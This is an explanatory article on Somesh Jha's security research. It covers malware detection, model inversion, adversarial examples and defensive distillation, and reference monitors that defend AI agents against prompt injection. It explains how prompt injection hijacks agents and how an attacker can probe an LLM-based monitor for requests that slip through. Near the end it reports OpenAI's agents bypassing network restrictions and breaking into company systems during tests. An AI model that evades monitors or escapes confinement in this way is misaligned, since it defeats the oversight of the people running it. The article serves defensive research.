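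The researchers also worked out which lines of a virus each scanner relied on. They hid different parts of the virus and checked whether the scanner still recognised it, halving the search area each time. The table gives the results for four of the viruses. The first number is the percentage of variants the scanner missed, and the number in brackets is the percentage of the virus's text the signature covered.

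| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 12 (3) | 12 (41) | 75 (100) |
| Melissa | 87 (100) | 100 (100) | 5 (23) |
| Lucky2 | 85 (6) | 100 (100) | 53 (22) |
| Yovp | 56 (7) | 100 (100) | 38 (20) |

Signatures that covered a whole virus missed most or all of its variants, because almost any change broke the match. Short signatures could fail too. Norton's signature for Lucky2 was a single line, but the scanner still missed 85 per cent of the variants. Short signatures also make false alarms more likely. While the researchers were editing the paper, an antivirus program on one of their computers quarantined the document as infected because it contained the table of signatures.

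The scanners had different strengths. McAfee's product, for instance, detected almost all the variants with renamed variables. Christodorescu and Jha warned readers not to use the results to rank the products, because the tests measured only how well they handled disguised programs.

### Matching behaviour

Both SAFE and the commercial scanners needed a description of each virus, and the number of viruses was growing quickly. *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2005) cited figures from the security company Symantec showing 445 new viruses and worms in the first half of 2002 and 7,360 in the second half of 2004. Many belonged to large families whose members shared code. Jha and Christodorescu worked with Sanjit Seshia, Dawn Song and Randal Bryant of Carnegie Mellon on a detector that could recognise a behaviour common to many variants.

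The detector uses templates, which are short sequences of instructions that describe a behaviour, with placeholders for registers, memory locations and constants. A program matches a template if some of its instructions have the same effect as the template, even if those instructions aren't next to one another.

Suppose a template sets A to some constant and later adds A to B. A program might set register 1 to 7, run ten other instructions and then add register 1 to register 2. The detector has to establish that register 1 still contains 7 just before the addition. If one of the ten instructions adds 1 to the register and another subtracts it again, the program matches because the value is unchanged, but it doesn't match if the subtraction is missing.

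Christodorescu and colleagues reported that the detector could recognise variants of malicious programs with relatively little extra running time, and that it withstood common disguises. *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, by Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, later supported the second claim with a proof that the method misses no variant produced by certain common kinds of rewriting.

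No detector can extend this guarantee to every program. Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that detecting viruses is undecidable in general. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the detector reports that it is harmless, and does nothing if the detector reports a virus. The detector would be wrong in both cases.

In their 2003 paper, Christodorescu and Jha pointed out that their problem was narrower, because they were looking for disguised versions of a known virus. They also took encouragement from a 2001 proof that no method can perfectly disguise every program. That proof gives only weak support, since it doesn't show that any particular virus is impossible to disguise. Even the narrower problem is partly undecidable, because a detector must recognize and ignore code that has no effect, and no algorithm can do that in every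 case. In practice, detectors handle common cases and miss or give up on others.

An analyst also has to write the templates. One template may cover a whole family of viruses, but the analyst must first identify the behaviour they share. A program that does harm in a new way won't match any template. A template that is too general causes false alarms, because harmless programs do some of the same things. For example, a template for "unpack hidden code and run it" would also match many ordinary compressed programs.

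## Attacking and defending machine-learning models

Unlike the programs in Jha's earlier work, which followed rules written by people, a machine-learning model gets its rules from examples, often records about real people. In his first major study of such models, in 2014, Jha examined how much private information an outsider could learn about a person from a model trained on medical data.

### Inferring a patient's genes

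Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little can leave a patient at risk of a stroke and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain part of the difference. Medical researchers built models that predict the dose from a patient's genes, age, weight and other details. Researchers in this field often keep the patient records private but publish the model.

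Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, showed that an attacker could use a dosing model to infer a patient's genes. They called this model inversion. The attacker has the model, statistics about its errors, the frequency of each gene variant, and some facts about the patient, including the dose that eventually suited them. The attack has four steps:

1. Choose one possible version of the gene and combine it with the known facts about the patient.
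2. Run the model and compare the predicted dose with the real one.
3. Give this version a weight, which is higher if the version is common and if the model often makes errors of that size.
4. Repeat for the other versions and pick the one with the highest weight.

Suppose three versions of a gene are equally common, and the model predicts a weekly dose of 40, 30 or 20 milligrams for a patient, depending on which version the patient has. The patient actually takes 21. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 milligrams, the three versions have probabilities of about 9, 37 and 54 per cent, so the attacker guesses the third.

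The researchers trained a model on 2,644 patients and then attacked it. They correctly inferred which version of the gene VKORC1 a patient had for up to 58 per cent of patients, compared with 36 per cent for always guessing the most common version. A model trained specifically to predict the gene was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For the gene CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common version, which was right for about 75 per cent of patients.

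Most of the gain for VKORC1 had little to do with whose records were in the training data. The attack was only about 3 points more accurate for patients in that data than for 853 others. Because the model is based on a real link between gene and dose, it exposes people who never took part in the research almost as much as those who did.

The team also tested a defence called differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. It guarantees that changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The factor is 2.7 when ε is 1 and 148 when ε is 5, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. When ε was 1 or less, the attack did little better than guessing. But in simulated 90-day clinical trials, dosing models with an ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times that of ordinary practice, in which every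 patient starts on the same dose. No setting they tried protected both the patients' genetic privacy and their health. Fredrikson and colleagues won a best-paper award for the study at the USENIX Security Symposium.

### Survey answers and faces

The next year, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) examined models that companies offer online. One service, BigML, hosted decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions. Customers could download some trees with the number of people in the training data who had followed each path. The researchers used these counts and a person's other survey answers to infer their answer to a sensitive question.

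One tree was trained on a survey about steak and risk-taking that also asked whether people had ever cheated on a partner. Among the 332 respondents, the attack produced no false positives, but it found only 21 per cent of those who had admitted cheating, or about 12 people. In a survey of 16,127 people about marriage, it inferred who had watched pornographic films. It again produced no false positives but found only 0.7 per cent of those who had, or roughly 20 people. Without the counts, about 60 per cent of its positive results in the second survey were wrong. The attack was much less reliable for people outside the training data, so most of the risk came from taking part in the surveys, unlike in the warfarin study.

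The second attack reconstructs a person's face from their name, using a face-recognition model that outputs a confidence score for each match. Starting from a blank image, the attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise that person's score. The researchers tried this on models trained to recognise 40 people, then asked online workers to match each reconstructed face to one of five photographs or say that none matched. For the simplest model, the workers were right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing.

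The attack reconstructed blurrier faces from two neural networks that were more complex. *The Secret Revealer* later described the results of early attempts to invert neural networks as unconvincing, and presented a method that inverted deep networks with high success rates.

Fredrikson and colleagues also found that simply rounding a model's confidence scores could counter attackers who can query the model but not download it. When the simplest model rounded its scores to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face. They did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

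Jha later returned to the question of why models leak information. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote, proves that when a model overfits, meaning it performs much better on its training data than on new data, an attacker can tell better than by chance whether a certain person's record was in the training data. Overfitting isn't necessary, though, because a malicious training program can hide that information in a model that barely overfits.

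### Defensive distillation

Jha was also working with Papernot and McDaniel on adversarial examples, which fool a neural network much as rewritten viruses had fooled malware detectors. One of their attacks calculates how strongly each pixel affects each of the network's possible answers, changes the most useful pixels, and repeats until the network gives the answer the attacker wants. On images of handwritten digits, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time and changed about 4 per cent of the pixels on average.

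Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence, which they published at a conference in 2016. It depends on the last step of a typical classifier, the softmax. The network first gives each class i a score zᵢ. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose a network gives an untidy 7 a score of 8 for "seven", 6 for "one" and 2 for "four":

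| Temperature | Seven | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 100 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

The order of the classes never changes, so the network still answers "seven" at every temperature.

Other researchers had invented distillation to train a small network to imitate a large one. In defensive distillation the two networks have the same design, and training has two stages:

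1. Train the first network at a high temperature on the ordinary labels, which say only that an image is a 7. Then run it on the training images and record its probabilities.
2. Train the second network on the same images at the same temperature, using the recorded probabilities as labels.

The defender then sets the temperature of the second network back to 1 and uses only that network.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than the ordinary labels, for example that a certain 7 looks rather like a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected this extra information to keep the second network from becoming overconfident and to make its output change more smoothly with the image. Their attack relied on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Distillation reduced these gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

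They tested the defence on handwritten digits and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They took 100 images from each set and tried to make the network mistake each image for each of the nine other classes. Without distillation, the attack succeeded in 95.89 per cent of attempts on the digits and 87.89 per cent on the photographs. Distillation at a temperature of 5 reduced these rates to about 25 and 67 per cent, and at a temperature of 100 to 0.45 and 5.11 per cent. The defence changed the networks' accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points.

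### The defeat of distillation

Carlini and Wagner broke the defence within a year. In July 2016, their *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* showed that a slightly modified version of an existing attack succeeded on 96.4 per cent of digit images, changing 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. The next month, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presented three new attacks, all of which succeeded every time on both digits and photographs.

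They also explained why the original attack had failed. A network that trains at a temperature of 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times as large, to make up for the division by T. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the scores stay large. In the example above, they would be 800, 600 and 200. The probability of "one" would be about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the usual 32-bit numbers, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradients usually become zero too, so the attacker can't tell which pixels to change.

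Distilled networks still had adversarial examples, almost as close to the original images as those for ordinary networks. An attacker could find them by working with the network's scores instead of its probabilities. One of the new attacks had to change an average of 16 pixels in a digit to fool an ordinary network and 19 to fool a distilled one. Raising the temperature had almost no effect on how much an attacker had to change an image.

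Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without analysing it. They made adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and the distilled network misclassified almost all of them too.

Papernot and colleagues had tested their defence with an attack designed for undefended networks. If such an attack fails, the network may have few adversarial examples, or the attack may just be unable to find them. A real attacker who learns about a defence will look for a way round it, so testers have to do the same. Carlini and Wagner advised designers to try a powerful attack directly on the defended network, and to show that adversarial examples made for an undefended network don't work on it.

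From 2018, Jha continued this work through the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), Jha, Christodorescu, Earlence Fernandes and others write that attackers still need little extra effort to get past the defences trained into language models.

### Treating the model as untrusted

Jha and his co-authors now argue that designers of AI agents should stop relying on the model for security. These agents read material such as web pages and emails and then act through tools. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, and the agent may follow them. Many developers try to prevent this by training the model to ignore such instructions.

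*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), which Jha co-wrote with Christodorescu, Fernandes and others, recommends adding the kind of protection that operating systems use. A phone, for example, blocks apps from accessing each other's files instead of relying on them to leave those files alone. Similarly, an agent's model should only be able to request actions. A separate component, the reference monitor, should check each request against a security policy and allow or refuse it.

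The monitor has to be predictable, so the researchers don't want to use a second language model as the monitor. They give the example of a monitor that refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests. If its mistakes were random, an attacker who made 100 forbidden requests would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who could work out which requests confuse the monitor would need far fewer attempts.

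The researchers examined eleven real attacks on products including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code, and identified which of five established security principles each product had violated:

| Principle | Meaning | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has only the access it needs for its task | 6 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers can't alter the parts that enforce security | 2 |
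| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request, with no way round it | 3 |
| Secure information flow | Private data can't reach places where it doesn't belong | 11 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people's mistakes, such as approving a request they don't understand | 2 |

All eleven attacks involved a failure to control the flow of information. An agent may need a user's location to find a restaurant, for example, but it shouldn't be able to send that location to an unknown server. A rule that only covers whether the agent may see the location can't allow the first use and block the second.

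The count is good evidence that old security problems have returned in new products. It is weaker evidence that the principles would have stopped the attacks, because the researchers chose the cases, classified them afterwards, and did not retry the attacks on products rebuilt with the missing protections.

### Objections and unsolved problems

In the 2026 paper, Jha and his co-authors concede that hardening a model can greatly reduce successful attacks, while outside controls take work to build, can slow an agent down and may stop it from doing useful things. A model can also judge meaning in a way that a fixed rule can't. They therefore support using both, as long as the final permission for a protected action doesn't depend on the model. They object to hardening as the only protection because a model can misread an ambiguous instruction or change its behaviour when an attacker changes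 the input.

Their own approach has several unsolved problems, the first of which is writing the policy. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent's task may be a single sentence from the user. An agent asked to comment on issue 745 in a software project needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, although the agent may already have read untrusted text.

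Someone also has to translate ordinary language into exact rules. A monitor can't enforce "Do not share sensitive data" until "sensitive" has a definition. A language model could do the translation, but nobody can guarantee that its rules would match what the user meant, and the monitor would enforce them even if they were wrong.

Checking actions at the right level is difficult too. An agent that controls a browser may produce only clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks captures little of what they do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites. Another system, CaMeL, has the model write its plan as a program, so ordinary software can check where data goes.

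Controlling information flow usually means labelling data and tracking the labels. A language model mixes everything it reads, so the only safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of all its inputs. If an agent reads a private calendar and a public web page, its summary of the web page counts as private, even if the summary uses nothing from the calendar. Before long almost everything has every label, and the agent can't do much without breaking a rule.

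Agents also need to follow some of the instructions they find, such as those in a new tool's documentation. A rule against following any outside instructions would prevent this, and researchers have no reliable way to separate useful instructions from harmful ones.

Finally, a capable agent might break out of the system that confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a case in which OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions during internal tests and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the model's safeguards were turned off, but no outside attacker was directing the agents. Jha and his co-authors argue that the restrictions had gaps that violated the paper's principles, so the case doesn't show that confinement can't work. This is a reasonable reading, but it makes their position hard to test, because they could explain almost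 any break-out afterwards as a failure to apply the principles fully. They accept that closing every gap is difficult, particularly when the barrier depends on large, general-purpose services.
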